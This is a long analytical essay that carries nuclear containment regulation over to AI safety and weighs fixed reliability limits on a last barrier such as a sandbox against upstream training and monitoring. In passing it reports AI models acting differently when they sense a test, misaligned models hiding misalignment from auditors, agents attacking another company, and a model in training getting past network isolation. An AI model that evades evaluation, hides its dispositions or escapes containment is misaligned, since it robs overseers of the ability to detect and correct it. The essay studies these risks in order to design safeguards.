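A plant with a weak containment was not necessarily dangerous. Zion's core damage frequency was about 3.4 × 10⁻⁴ a year and its probability of early containment failure given core damage was 0.014, which gives about 5 × 10⁻⁶ early containment failures a year. Grand Gulf's containment would fail early in half of core damage accidents, but its core damage frequency was on the order of 10⁻⁶ a year, so early containment failures were still less frequent there than at Zion. Changes to Zion's equipment later cut its estimated core damage frequency to about 6 × 10⁻⁵ a year and its early containment failures to about 8 × 10⁻⁷ a year, roughly comparable to Grand Gulf's. The two plants resemble Designs A and B. An aggregate target would treat them alike, but a limit of 0.1 on the probability of early containment failure would pass Zion and reject Grand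 Gulf.

Even Zion passes only if the limit counts early failures alone. Its containment had a further 24% chance of failing late, mainly because molten fuel would melt through the concrete floor. If late failures and the 0.6% chance of bypass are also counted, q is about 0.26.

The NRC then had to decide what to do about containments already in use. Its *Issue 157* reviews the programme that followed, which began with the Mark I, the type used at Fukushima Daiichi. In 1992, 24 American reactors had Mark I containments. Analysts thought a core melt at Peach Bottom was fairly unlikely, but they found that a large one could severely challenge the containment. The staff considered six kinds of improvement, including better hydrogen control, a backup water supply, and a "hardened" vent with pipes strong enough for a severe accident. Some plants would have vented through sheet-metal ducts that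 were likely to burst and fill the reactor building with steam and radioactive gas.

Cost helped decide the matter. The staff calculated how much radiation dose each package would spare the public per million dollars. Hardened vents, combined with faster action on a rule about losing electrical power, would avert between 4,060 and 9,630 person-rem (a measure of the total dose to a population). The same action combined with a backup water supply would avert only 62 to 190. The staff nonetheless recommended ordering the whole set. The Commission instead sped up the rule on power, approved vents for companies that volunteered to install them, had the case for imposing vents on the others studied, and asked companies to consider the remaining measures themselves. For the other containment types, the NRC's *Completion of Containment Performance Improvement Program* reported that the programme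 had produced no new requirements. Improvements at existing plants therefore had to pass a cost-benefit test, while new designs had a goal of 0.1.

### Structuralists and rationalists

By the late 1990s the NRC was trying to base more of its rules on risk estimates, and some of its advisers thought that defence in depth was getting in the way. The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards (ACRS), a body of outside experts, made this case in a May 1999 letter to the NRC's chairman, *The Role of Defense in Depth in a Risk-Informed Regulatory System*. The committee complained of "seemingly arbitrary appeals to defense in depth" that had blocked changes which risk analysis supported.

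The committee had in mind four cases in which someone could invoke defence in depth without having to show how much safety was at stake. The NRC had been reluctant to set new leakage limits for the thin tubes in steam generators, because the tubes were one of the barriers. It had delayed plans to let risk estimates guide which plant changes needed approval. It had also been too cautious about relaxing quality checks on less important equipment, and slow to write rules for digital control systems.

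A paper attached to the letter, by Sorensen, Apostolakis, Kress and Powers, explained the dispute as a clash between two views. On the structuralist view, a safe plant must have certain lines of defence, which designers find by repeatedly asking, "What if this barrier or safety feature fails?" The federal regulations contain the answers. Structuralists will not rely on prevention alone, so they require a reactor to have a containment and an emergency plan however small the estimated chance of needing them. They accept that risk analysis can measure how good the defences are, but not that a low risk estimate justifies leaving one out.

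On the rationalist view, defence in depth exists to compensate for what the risk analysis leaves out or gets wrong. A rationalist sets numerical targets, analyses whether the plant meets them, and then assesses how uncertain the analysis is and what extra protection would make up for that uncertainty. According to the letter, the amount of extra protection should increase with the uncertainty. This view therefore gives no reason to add a barrier where the estimates are good.

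Design B has excellent upstream safeguards but no last barrier. A structuralist rejects it outright for lacking that barrier, while a rationalist accepts it if there is good enough evidence that the upstream safeguards fail together only once in 100,000 years.

Sorensen and his co-authors granted that the structuralist approach had served the industry well on safety, but wrote that it had sometimes imposed excessive burdens. It had also missed some serious accidents, such as a break in low-pressure piping that bypasses the containment, because nobody had analysed the plant as a whole. They added that neither this approach nor its rival offered a reliable way to tell when a plant had enough defence in depth. Both depended on knowledgeable people discussing the risks and agreeing.

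The paper proposed a compromise in which regulators would take the structuralist approach to the main lines of defence, setting separate goals for such things as core damage, containment failure or large early releases. Below that level they would take the rationalist approach, adding protection only where the analysis was weak or missing. How far down the structuralist part should reach was a policy question. The paper described this as a pragmatic arrangement for the time being, with the purely rationalist approach expected to provide the stronger theoretical foundation once risk models could handle most of what mattered.

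Fire protection is an example of how the lower level would work. To estimate how often a fire destroys the cables of several safety systems at once, analysts multiply the recorded rate of fires by their own guesses about how many would be large enough and in a place where they could reach those cables. These guesses are very uncertain, so the letter recommends strict controls and inspections in those places. The analyses of the time left out the effects of smoke, so the committee would simply prescribe barriers to keep it from spreading.

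According to the letter, if regulators applied the purely rationalist view even to the main lines of defence, "it is conceivable" that a reactor could meet its target for large early releases without a containment. The letter's target was 10⁻⁵ a year, so a reactor with a core damage frequency below that would meet it even if every core damage accident caused a large early release. GE estimated a core damage frequency of 6 × 10⁻⁶ a year for its new reactor. On that estimate, the reactor could have met the 10⁻⁵ target without a containment, but not the stricter goal of 10⁻⁶ for large releases from new designs.

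I don't think this refutes the rationalist view, since a rationalist would want to know how far to trust the 6 × 10⁻⁶.

 The letter's own answer to that question was a limit on uncertainty, which it introduced with an example.

### When a containment that fails half the time is good enough

In its letter, the committee considered a hypothetical plant with a core damage frequency of 10⁻⁴ a year. According to NUREG-1150, such a plant would generally meet the health objective for prompt deaths even if its containment failed in about half of those accidents. The committee used a limit of 10⁻⁵ a year on large early releases as a stand-in for that objective. It then asked whether such a plant would have enough defence in depth.

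The plant's core damage frequency of 10⁻⁴ a year and containment failure probability of 0.5 give 5 × 10⁻⁵ containment failures a year, five times the limit of 10⁻⁵. The letter contains no explanation for the gap, but the most likely reason is that the 0.5 covers every kind of containment failure, while the limit covers only releases that are both large and early. The two figures are consistent if at most one in five containment failures causes such a release.

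Zion's results make this explanation plausible. Early failure and bypass together accounted for 0.02 of its total failure probability of 0.26, or about one failure in 13. With the same proportions and core damage at 10⁻⁴ a year, a containment that failed half the time would produce early failures or bypasses at about 4 × 10⁻⁶ a year, comfortably within the limit. The explanation does not work for every plant, however. Peach Bottom's probability of early failure alone was 0.56, so at the same core damage frequency it would exceed the limit unless most of its early failures released little. Whether a failure probability of 0.5 is "generally sufficient" therefore also depends on the mix of failures.

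### A limit on uncertainty

The committee proposed that a plant pass three tests: a limit on core damage, a limit on large early releases, and a limit on the uncertainty in the estimate of large early releases. If that uncertainty is too great, the plant lacks defence in depth, even if its average estimate is acceptable. The designer can then improve the containment, or reduce the estimated frequency of large early releases until the remaining uncertainty is tolerable. The regulator could accept more uncertainty the further the estimate falls below the limit.

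Suppose two reactors both have an average estimate of 5 × 10⁻⁶ large early releases a year. Analysts are 95% confident that the true figure is below 10⁻⁵ for the first reactor, but only that it is below 10⁻⁴ for the second. Both meet a target for the average, but the second fails a suitable limit on uncertainty. A separate requirement of q ≤ 0.1 would not distinguish between them, because it sets the same limit however well a reactor is understood.

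A better containment would help a plant meet a limit on the highest plausible release frequency, but not a limit on the ratio of that frequency to the average estimate. Suppose the true core damage frequency could be ten times the average estimate, and the probability that core damage leads to a release is known exactly. Halving that probability halves both the average estimate of release frequency and its highest plausible value, so the ratio is still ten.

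The larger difficulty is that analysts have to report their own uncertainty. The committee distinguished epistemic uncertainty, which comes from lack of knowledge, from aleatory uncertainty, which comes from chance. It admitted that some of the total could not be calculated and suggested setting the limit low enough to leave room for the part left out, which means guessing its size. An analyst who overlooks a whole class of accidents will tend to report a narrower range than a careful one who includes it, and so will pass more easily. A structural requirement for containment avoids this problem because it applies whatever the analyst reports.

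The committee also wanted to make core damage frequency a fundamental safety goal. An NRC (2000) voting record shows one reason for hesitation, which was that the agency's mission was to protect the public and the environment, while protecting the reactor itself was the owner's responsibility. The same reasoning applies to any limit on f.

### From a number to a rule about barriers

The NRC used different forms of requirement for different purposes. Regulatory Guide 1.174, published in 1998, covers changes to existing plants. According to Sorensen and his co-authors, a company can use risk estimates to justify a change, but the change must also be consistent with defence in depth. Under the guide, this means balancing the prevention of core damage, the prevention of containment failure and the limiting of consequences. The guide makes defence in depth a separate condition but does not set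 a fixed failure probability for the containment.

Some new kinds of reactor have no conventional containment building. The Commission had allowed for this in 1990, when it said that containment objectives could differ between classes of reactor and mentioned "confinement instead of containment". In 2018 it approved an approach called functional containment, which requires a barrier, or several barriers together, to limit the escape of radioactive material. In some gas-cooled designs, ceramic coatings around tiny particles of fuel provide much of this containment. Because the requirement applies to a function rather than a building, it is harder to say which barrier is the last.

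The NRC's 2024 proposal for a new set of reactor rules, 10 CFR Part 53, took a similar approach. Its section on defence in depth, 53.250, called for measures to compensate for uncertainty, which is the rationalist's reason for having them. It also included a structuralist rule that designers should not rely exclusively on any single design feature, human action or programme, however robust, to meet the safety criteria. The proposal did not set an equivalent of the 0.1.

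### What does not carry over to AI

Nuclear engineers had extensive data for estimating f and q. For the later GE design, analysts took the frequency of many events that could start an accident from the operating record of American plants, and the failure rates of pumps, valves and batteries from industry data. Even so, the NRC's staff sent GE more than 200 questions about the analysis. No comparable record exists of how well sandboxes contain AI systems after training and monitoring have failed to stop them.

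Physics also limits what can happen inside a containment. Engineers could estimate that Zion's containment would fail at nearly three times its design pressure, and ask which accidents would produce that much pressure. They still disagreed about how molten fuel behaves, but they knew roughly what the building had to withstand. A sandbox has no equivalent failure pressure, and it may hold against millions of ordinary programs but fail on one unusual sequence of commands.

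Unlike molten fuel, an AI agent might look for the weakest part of its containment, and a more capable agent might find a weakness that an earlier one had missed. The value of q for a sandbox therefore depends on the model inside it, and a developer would have to estimate it again for each new model. The 24-hour rule is also hard to transfer. Radioactivity in the air of a containment decays on its own, but a sandbox that holds for 24 hours helps only if someone uses that time to stop the agent.

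For a rationalist, poorer estimates of f are a reason to want more protection from the last barrier. But estimates of q are poorer too, so a developer would have much more trouble showing that a sandbox fails on fewer than one demand in ten than GE had arguing the same of its containment.

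## The argument from unreliable risk estimates

The main argument for a separate requirement starts from doubt about f, the upstream failure frequency. It has four steps:

1. Estimates of f are unreliable, above all when they are very low.
2. The estimate of total risk does not fully count that unreliability.
3. A working last barrier limits the damage if f is much higher than the estimate.
4. The last barrier should therefore meet a fixed standard, q*, whatever the developer says f is.

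A rationalist in the nuclear debate could accept the first three steps. Structuralists and rationalists disagree about the fourth, because it sets the standard regardless of how good the risk estimate is.

### How reliable are estimates of f?

For a reactor's containment, f is the frequency of core damage, and there have been enough accidents to compare with the estimates. *Probabilistic Risk Assessment and Regulatory Decisionmaking* (Siu, Stutzke and colleagues, 2016) made this comparison for the NRC after the Fukushima accident. Several analysts had divided the number of past accidents by the years that reactors had operated worldwide, and got about 10⁻⁴ to 2 × 10⁻³ per reactor-year, depending on which accidents and reactors they counted. Risk models of individual American plants gave 4 × 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁴, so the two ranges meet only at about 10⁻⁴.

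Critics of the NRC took the gap as a sign that the models underestimated the risk. Siu and colleagues disagreed, because a worldwide average ignores differences between designs and sites, as well as the improvements operators have made to their plants since Three Mile Island. The highest figure in the historical range also depends on counting the three Fukushima meltdowns as independent events in about 1,900 reactor-years of similar designs. Counting them as one event would reduce that figure to about 5 × 10⁻⁴.

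The American record is a fairer test of American models, and it is consistent with them. US reactors of the usual type had one core damage accident in about 3,840 reactor-years. Plant studies from the mid-1990s implied an average rate of roughly 10⁻⁴ such accidents per reactor-year. If that had been the true rate throughout, the chance of at least one accident by then would have been about one in three.

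But the same record is almost useless for checking much lower estimates. For new reactor designs, Siu and colleagues report estimates as low as 4 × 10⁻⁸ a year. At that rate, 3,840 reactor-years would produce 0.00015 accidents on average. If the estimate were a hundred times too low, the average would be 0.015. We would expect to see no accidents in either case, so the lower an estimate of f is, the more it depends on the model behind it.

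AI developers have no such record of failures to count. In *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming*, Balesni, Hobbhahn and colleagues (2024) instead split the probability of disaster into the chance that a system can scheme, the chance that it will if it can, and the chance that it causes an unacceptable outcome if it does. Scheming here means covertly pursuing goals the system's developers did not intend. The first two factors correspond roughly to f, and the third to q. They recommend the split as an aid to thinking but expect that any numbers used in it today "would very likely be miscalibrated". They also consider the science of alignment too immature for a safety case to rest on the second factor. A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a stated use.

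Developers have done a lot of testing since then, but a test is a poor guide to f if models behave differently when tested. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared how six models behaved in a safety test and in similar situations in real use at OpenAI. The test checked whether an agent heeds warnings it comes across during a task. All six models did worse in the test than in real use, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points according to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026).

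The models' guesses about the test seem to explain much of the gap. In their written reasoning, they mentioned being tested in 57% to 84% of test cases, against 5% to 24% of real ones. When a model correctly guessed that the test was about heeding warnings, it succeeded 61.3% of the time. When it thought it had to resist malicious instructions planted in its material, it succeeded only 22.8% of the time, perhaps because it took the warnings for a trick. Hsu and Arnesen then varied what they told the models. Telling them only that they were being tested made no significant difference, but telling them the right purpose moved the results substantially in one direction, and telling them the wrong purpose moved the results substantially in the other.

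In this case the test made the models look worse than they were, so an estimate of f based on it would have been too high. That counts against any simple claim that developers' tests make their models look better than they are. However, Hsu and Arnesen matched tests to real cases only approximately, and a different test could be wrong in the other direction. Redwood Research, an AI safety research organisation, argues that auditors should not expect to catch a misaligned model that often detects when it is being audited and can then hide its misalignment.

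If Design B's system has ten opportunities a year to cause the incident, as Design A's does, its training and monitoring must not fail together more than once in a million opportunities. A test can't establish a rate that low if its result shifts by tens of percentage points depending on what the model guesses the test is for.

OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) describes two methods besides fixed tests: watching models during training and use, and setting AI agents to search hard for bad behaviour. The searches can show that a kind of failure is possible, but their results depend on the searchers' methods, access and resources. РБК-Україна's *OpenAI виявила сліпу зону безпеки ШІ* (2026) reports that they do not show how often the failure occurs in real use, which is what f measures. Infobae adds that each generation of models is better at detecting tests, so a test that is realistic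 enough for one model may not be realistic enough for the next.

Despite these problems, f is still worth estimating, because an aggregate target cannot work without an estimate. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) compares AI with the last flight of the space shuttle *Challenger*, where engineers who feared a disaster had no large statistical trials to draw on either. People managing risks often have to make decisions with imprecise and contested probabilities. The remaining problem is how to handle the chance that the estimate of f is badly wrong.

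### The chance that the safety argument is wrong

A developer that reports f = 10⁻⁵ is reporting what f would be if its reasoning were sound. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, made this point about estimates of catastrophic risk in general. Let X be the catastrophe, and let A mean that the argument in the risk report is sound. Then

**P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A).**

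The risk report gives only P(X | A), the probability of catastrophe if the argument is sound. Suppose this is one in a billion, but there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the argument has a flaw, and a 1 in 1,000 chance of catastrophe if it does. The second term of the formula is then one in a million. The total is about a thousand times the reported figure, and almost all of it comes from the possibility that the argument is flawed.

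Ord and colleagues collected evidence on how common mistakes are. One study estimated that journals would retract between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 biomedical papers if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. The true rate of serious errors is probably higher, since many never lead to a retraction. In hospitals, where mistakes can be fatal, about 1–2% of drug administrations involve a dosing error.

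Their test case is the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva, but they also examine a safety analysis for an earlier American machine, the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider. That analysis put the risk of creating a form of matter that could destroy the Earth at below 2 × 10⁻⁹ a year. The argument had about 30 steps. Even if each step had only a 1 in 10,000 chance of containing an error, the chance of at least one error would be 0.3%, which is more than a million times the estimated risk. Two other researchers, Tegmark and Bostrom, found a real gap in the analysis after the American collider had been running for five years.

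*Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) describes a more extreme case, in which a physicist spoke of probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰ for a black-hole disaster at the Large Hadron Collider. That estimate may be correct if the physics is right, but nobody can be that sure of the physics.

Risk assessments already partly allow for such mistakes. The NRC's guidance compares a plant's mean estimate with its guidelines, and a mean gives weight to bad possibilities. In an example from Siu and colleagues, analysts are 90% confident that core damage frequency lies between 10⁻⁶ and 10⁻⁴ a year. Their median estimate is 10⁻⁵, but the high values pull the mean up to 2.7 × 10⁻⁵.

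However, the mean reflects only the uncertainties that analysts include. According to Siu and colleagues, published ranges typically cover uncertainty about a model's inputs, such as how often a pump fails, but not the possibility that the model itself is wrong. Analysts also usually put no number on accidents they may have failed to think of. Most of the recent estimates for American plants came with no range. AI safety cases are at an even earlier stage. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, calls them an aspiration and acknowledges that it will be hard to make them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power.

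### Applying the formula to Design B

Design B, from the example of two designs with the same risk, has no working last barrier. Its estimated f of 10⁻⁵ a year exactly meets the target T. Suppose there is a 1% chance that the developer's argument is wrong and f is really 0.1 a year, or one failure a decade. With ten opportunities a year, this would happen if the model misbehaved on one occasion in 100 and the monitor caught none of it. The risk becomes

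**0.99 × 10⁻⁵ + 0.01 × 0.1 ≈ 10⁻³ a year,**

which is a hundred times the target. The scenario that the developer is 99% sure is false accounts for about 99% of the risk.

Uncertainty about f can raise the risk far more than it can lower it, because f can be far above the estimate of 10⁻⁵ but only slightly below it. A 1% chance that f is really zero would reduce the risk by 1%, while a 1% chance that it is 0.1 would raise the risk a hundredfold. Ord and colleagues give the same answer to the objection that the true probability could also be lower than the estimate, and add that the reverse holds for estimates close to certainty.

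A better objection is that a flawed argument can still have a true conclusion. When Tegmark and Bostrom repaired the collider analysis, they found a risk below 10⁻¹² a year, lower than the original bound. If a mistake in Design B's safety case meant that f was 10⁻³ rather than 0.1, a 1% chance of that mistake would only double the estimated risk. The argument therefore works only if f could plausibly be thousands of times higher than estimated. I find this much easier to believe of an AI system than of a collider, because current models do misbehave, and a very low f depends on training and monitoring that nobody has shown to be nearly perfect.

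Ord and colleagues argue that a second, independent argument for safety can reduce the doubt left by the first. This is their answer to another possible objection, that the formula would cast doubt on every claim of safety because no argument for safety is certain. Physicists have given three arguments about black holes from a collider, each of which matters only if the earlier ones fail: the black holes would decay quickly, any stable ones would keep an electric charge, and stable, neutral ones dangerous to the Earth would already have destroyed stars that astronomers can see.

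They also consider that their own reasoning may be wrong. Someone who is 90% sure it is wrong, and who would accept Design B's estimate if it were, should still put the design's risk at about 1.1 × 10⁻⁴, eleven times the target.

### What a last barrier adds

The developer of Design B could look for a second argument that f is low, or add a barrier that works even if the first argument is wrong. The barrier multiplies the whole risk by q. With q = 0.1, Design B's risk falls from about 10⁻³ to about 10⁻⁴ a year, and with q = 0.01 it falls to about 10⁻⁵, roughly the target. This assumes that the barrier covers the path and that whatever made f wrong has not also weakened the barrier.

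A last barrier also limits the risk whatever the value of f. If the system has only ten opportunities a year to cause the incident, f cannot be higher than ten. A barrier with q = 0.1 then guarantees an average of no more than one incident a year, which is a weak guarantee for a serious incident. Meeting the target of 10⁻⁵ without relying on training or monitoring would require a q of one in a million.

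The rationalist has a strong reply to the fourth step. An assessor who took the 1% chance seriously would include it in f. The average value of f is then about 1.01 × 10⁻³ a year, so the target itself requires

**q ≤ 10⁻⁵ / (1.01 × 10⁻³) ≈ 0.0099.**

This is about ten times stricter than the fixed limit of 0.1. Meeting only the fixed limit would leave Design B at ten times the target, in the case that was supposed to justify the limit. On this view, the problem is an incomplete estimate of f, and the solution is to complete it.

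With these numbers, the fixed limit of 0.1 is stricter than the calculated limit only if the assessor puts the chance of the mistake below about 1 in 1,100. At 1 in 1,000, the bottom of the retraction range, the calculated limit is 0.091, which is already stricter than 0.1. The fixed limit therefore adds a constraint only when a developer is extremely confident in its safety case or has not considered how likely the case is to be wrong.

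Siu and colleagues' account of nuclear practice suggests that the second situation is common. A defender of the fixed limit can say it protects the public from assessors who leave their own fallibility out of their estimates. The rationalist could respond by requiring every safety case to include at least a 1% chance that f is really 0.1. But this would add about 10⁻³ to every estimate of f, so the limit on q would be about 0.01 for any developer claiming a very low f. The requirement would then act as a fixed limit on the barrier. Its value would at least have a known source, whereas the argument from uncertainty alone gives no reason to choose 0.1.

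### Why the last barrier and not every layer?

Estimates of q can be wrong, just like estimates of f. Design A, with f = 10⁻² and a sandbox with q = 10⁻³, illustrates the effect of a wrong estimate of q.

| Design | Source of doubt | Risk per year | Compared with T |
|---|---|---|---|
| B, no working last barrier | 1% chance that f = 0.1 | 1.0 × 10⁻³ | About 100 times |
| B, with a barrier of q = 0.1 | 1% chance that f = 0.1 | 1.0 × 10⁻⁴ | About 10 times |
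| B, with a barrier of q = 0.01 | 1% chance that f = 0.1 | 1.0 × 10⁻⁵ | About equal |
| A, sandbox with q = 10⁻³ | 1% chance that f = 0.1 | 1.1 × 10⁻⁵ | About 1.1 times |
| A, sandbox with q = 10⁻³ | 1% chance that q = 1 | 1.1 × 10⁻⁴ | About 11 times |

The error in f that ruins Design B barely affects Design A, but a 1% chance that Design A's sandbox does not work at all raises its risk to eleven times the target. This comparison slightly favors the upstream safeguards, because an f of 0.1 is only ten times Design A's estimate. If there were a 1% chance that its training and monitoring were both worthless, making f ten a year, the risk would also be about 1.1 × 10⁻⁴. Design A is equally exposed to a total failure of its upstream safeguards or its sandbox because each lets through one case in 1,000.

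Suppose Design C has no upstream safeguards and an extremely good sandbox. The sandbox is needed on all ten occasions a year and is estimated to fail on one in a million, so the estimated risk is again 10⁻⁵. Design C meets the aggregate target and would pass any separate requirement for the last barrier that anyone is likely to set. But it relies on one unproven estimate, just as Design B does. If there is a 1% chance that the sandbox does not work, the risk is about 0.1 a year, or 10,000 times the target.

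Something close to Design C can occur during development. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* explains that models in development may not yet have completed their safety and alignment training, so safety depends more on containment. The Chinese technology site IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* reports that OpenAI concluded from its agents' attack on the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026 that it could not rely on sandboxes alone to contain highly capable models. In September, a model in training got past its network isolation and gained limited internet access, and OpenAI stopped training and testing its most capable models for 11 days.

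The argument from uncertainty therefore supports a minimum standard for every important layer, or a rule against relying on any single layer. Defenders of a requirement specific to the last barrier need a further reason to justify it.

One possible reason is that the last barrier is needed whatever went wrong before it. An estimate of f includes only the causes of failure that someone thought of, and the earlier safeguards may do nothing about other causes. For example, an outsider might take over an agent's account and give it harmful orders. Training the model to pursue its developer's goals may not help if the orders appear to come from the developer, but a sandbox would still limit which machines the agent could reach. The last barrier reduces harm from both foreseen and unforeseen causes on its path, although it can't reduce harm that bypasses it.

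The last barrier may also be easier to inspect. Engineers can list the connections through a sandbox's boundary and try to get through them, whereas someone assessing alignment has to infer a model's dispositions from its behaviour. OpenAI used its strongest models to attack its own containment, and they found weaknesses. Finding weaknesses is useful, but it is easier than showing that none remain. This advantage also applies more to sandboxes than to last barriers in general. When the last barrier is a filter on a chatbot's answers, it may itself be an AI model and no easier to inspect than the monitors before it.

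A third and, I think, better reason is that a last barrier lets the developer find out that its estimate of f was wrong before anyone is harmed. Suppose Design B gets a barrier with q = 0.1, and one year the barrier is needed. The probability of such a year is about 10% if f is 0.1 and about 1 in 100,000 if f is 10⁻⁵. The developer began 99% sure of the lower figure, but after this one event the odds are about 100 to 1 that it was wrong.

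Nine times in ten, the barrier will hold and the developer can improve its training and monitoring before the next demand. Without the barrier, the first evidence of a problem would be the incident itself. Ord and colleagues similarly suggest checking estimates of catastrophic risk against smaller, more frequent events. The formula f × q does not capture the benefit of these improvements, because it treats f as constant. The benefit also depends on someone noticing that the barrier was needed, since a developer learns nothing from an escape attempt that a sandbox blocks but does not record.

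Any safeguard with another behind it can fail and produce a near miss of this kind, but when all the earlier safeguards fail, only a working last barrier can keep the result a near miss. This is a special reason to set a minimum standard for the last barrier. There is still a case for minimum standards for earlier safeguards, because a design that relies wholly on its last barrier produces no near misses of this kind, and every failure of that barrier is an incident.

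### The argument from incentives

A developer usually estimates its own f and benefits from a low estimate. If the limit on q is T/f, each tenfold reduction in the reported f lets the barrier fail ten times as often. With T at 10⁻⁵, a developer that reports f as 10⁻³ needs a barrier that fails at most once in 100 demands, one that reports 10⁻⁴ needs a barrier that fails at most once in ten, and one that reports 10⁻⁵ needs no barrier. Outsiders will find it hard to tell which of these figures is accurate.

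A fixed limit of 0.1 removes part of this reward. The developer still benefits from lowering its reported f to 10⁻⁴, but reporting a lower value no longer excuses it from having a barrier.

This matters even if developers are honest. Ord and colleagues warn of expectation bias, the tendency to reach the answer one wants, and note that people who build risk models usually want a particular answer. For example, a developer could cite Hsu and Arnesen's study as evidence that safety tests exaggerate misbehaviour, and adjust f downwards. The adjustment might well be correct for the test and models in that study, but the developer would have less reason to look for tests that understate misbehaviour.

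Commercial pressure makes the problem worse, because any company that competes on speed has a reason to prefer a low estimate. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that California, in a lawsuit against OpenAI, alleges a culture that "prioritizes growth and rapid model development over safety and accountability".

Outside assessors could weaken the argument by checking f themselves. In November 2026, OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, and promised them access to some of the internal resources that its own researchers use. Apollo will examine whether training encouraged models to subvert their developers' intentions and whether any have tried to do so in internal use, both of which bear directly on f.

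The blogger thezvi describes the limits of this access in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its reports, including evidence for a conclusion, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what it learns from conversations with staff only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Apollo may tell readers when these limits affect its conclusions. Outsiders will therefore know more about f than before, but may still have to take some of the evidence on trust.

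A fixed limit on q also gives the developer a reason to test the barrier against weak attackers or define failure narrowly. The argument from incentives works only if outsiders can check q better than they can check f. This is plausible for a sandbox, because an assessor can attack it directly without waiting for training and monitoring to fail. It is less plausible when the last barrier is a tired engineer with the authority to stop an agent.

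Where outsiders do have that advantage, the rationalist's reply is much less effective against the incentive argument than against the argument from uncertainty. The limit of 0.0099 on q depended on an assessor who admitted a 1% chance of being badly wrong. If the developer makes the assessment, it can understate that chance as easily as it can understate f. Reporting one in 10,000 instead of 1% would loosen the limit to 0.5.

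## When one cause defeats several safeguards

The estimate for Design A multiplied the rate at which training fails by the share of those failures that the monitor misses, and then by the share that the sandbox lets through. This is correct only if each number describes what happens once the earlier safeguards have failed. For any two safeguards A and B,

**P(both fail) = P(A fails) × P(B fails | A has failed).**

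Testing B by itself shows only how often B fails in general. The last term of the formula is the conditional failure probability q. The general failure rate can be used for q if the failures are independent, meaning that B is no more likely to fail when A has failed than at any other time. A test of B by itself therefore does not necessarily measure q.

Safeguards can provide far less protection when they fail together than when they fail independently. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) considers ten safety techniques that each fail one time in ten. If the failures are independent, all ten techniques fail together one time in 10 billion. If the techniques always fail together, all ten fail one time in ten, so using ten gives no more protection than using one.

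### The beta factor

Reliability engineers often describe partial dependence with a beta factor, the fraction of a component's failures whose cause also disables its partner. Suppose a monitor and a sandbox each fail on 1% of occasions, and a tenth of those failures have a shared cause. The shared cause then defeats both on 0.1% of occasions. Each also fails independently on 0.9% of occasions, and these failures coincide on 0.9% × 0.9%, or about 0.008%. Both safeguards therefore fail on about 0.108% of occasions, almost eleven times the 0.01% (1% × 1%) expected if all their failures were independent.

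| Share of failures with a common cause | Both fail | Sandbox fails, given that the monitor has failed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.010% | 1.0% |
| 1% | 0.020% | 2.0% |
| 5% | 0.059% | 5.9% |
| 10% | 0.108% | 10.8% |
| 50% | 0.503% | 50.3% |

When a tenth of the failures have a common cause, the sandbox fails 10.8% of the time once the monitor has failed. This exceeds the limit of q* = 0.1, even though the sandbox would fail only 1% of the time in separate tests. Removing every fault that belongs to the sandbox alone would lower q only from 10.8% to 10%.

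Eslamimehr (2026), in *SAGE*, proves a general version for any number of layers. Let γ be the probability of a shared cause that defeats all of them. The probability that every layer fails is then at most γ + (1 − γ) × (the product of the layers' probabilities of failing from other causes). Adding layers shrinks the product but does not change γ, so a developer cannot use this bound to show that the system fails less often than γ. The paper also shows that, for any kind of dependence between the layers, they all fail together no more often than the most reliable one fails.

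Design A needs a q of 10⁻³ to meet its target, so at most one in 1,000 of its upstream failures can have a cause that also defeats the sandbox. A limit of 0.1 would allow up to one in ten. Counting how often a sandbox stops ordinary programs does little to support even the looser claim, which is about how often upstream failures and sandbox failures share a cause.

### Twenty-seven programs

Software engineers once hoped that programs written separately would fail independently. In N-version programming, several teams write programs from the same specification, a computer runs them all, and the majority answer wins. Knight and Leveson tested the idea in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* with 27 students, nine at the University of Virginia and 18 at the University of California, Irvine.

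Each student wrote a program to decide whether radar reflections came from a threat and, if so, to launch an interceptor. The students agreed not to discuss the work, and each program had to pass 200 random tests. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on a million random cases and compared the answers with those of a trusted reference program. Six programs never failed, and 23 were right in more than 99.9% of cases. But at least two programs failed together on 1,255 cases, about ten times the roughly 126 expected if the programs had failed independently at their individual rates. Eight programs failed together on two of the cases.

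Testing safeguards separately can be misleading. One Virginia program failed on 323 of the million cases. One Irvine program failed on 936, fewer than one in 1,000, but these included all 323 that the Virginia program failed on. The Irvine program would have had a q of 1 as a backup to the Virginia program. Many other pairs from the two universities never failed together, so dependence has to be measured for the pair of safeguards in use.

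About half of the faults appeared in two or more programs. Knight and Leveson did not blame the specification. Some students had assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles was equivalent to comparing the angles, which is untrue when a computer rounds its numbers. More than one forgot that three points also lie on a straight line when the angle between them is 180 degrees.

The experiment covered one small problem, and Knight and Leveson warned that their result might not extend to others. They claimed only that N-version programming might be less reliable than the theory predicted, not that it was useless. Some of its proponents attacked the work anyway. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson accused these critics of making inaccurate statements about it.

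A repetition with AI has since given a similar result. Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, gave the same specification to five coding-agent systems, using 23 models and three programming languages. Of the 69 attempts, 48 produced programs that passed the 200 tests. On a million cases, two or more of these programs failed together 429 times, compared with about 115 expected if their failures were independent. Programs written in different languages also failed together. In 146 such pairs, both programs sometimes failed, and in 81 of those pairs they failed on exactly the same cases. The most common mistake was to calculate the circle that passes through three points when the specification called for the smallest circle that contains them.

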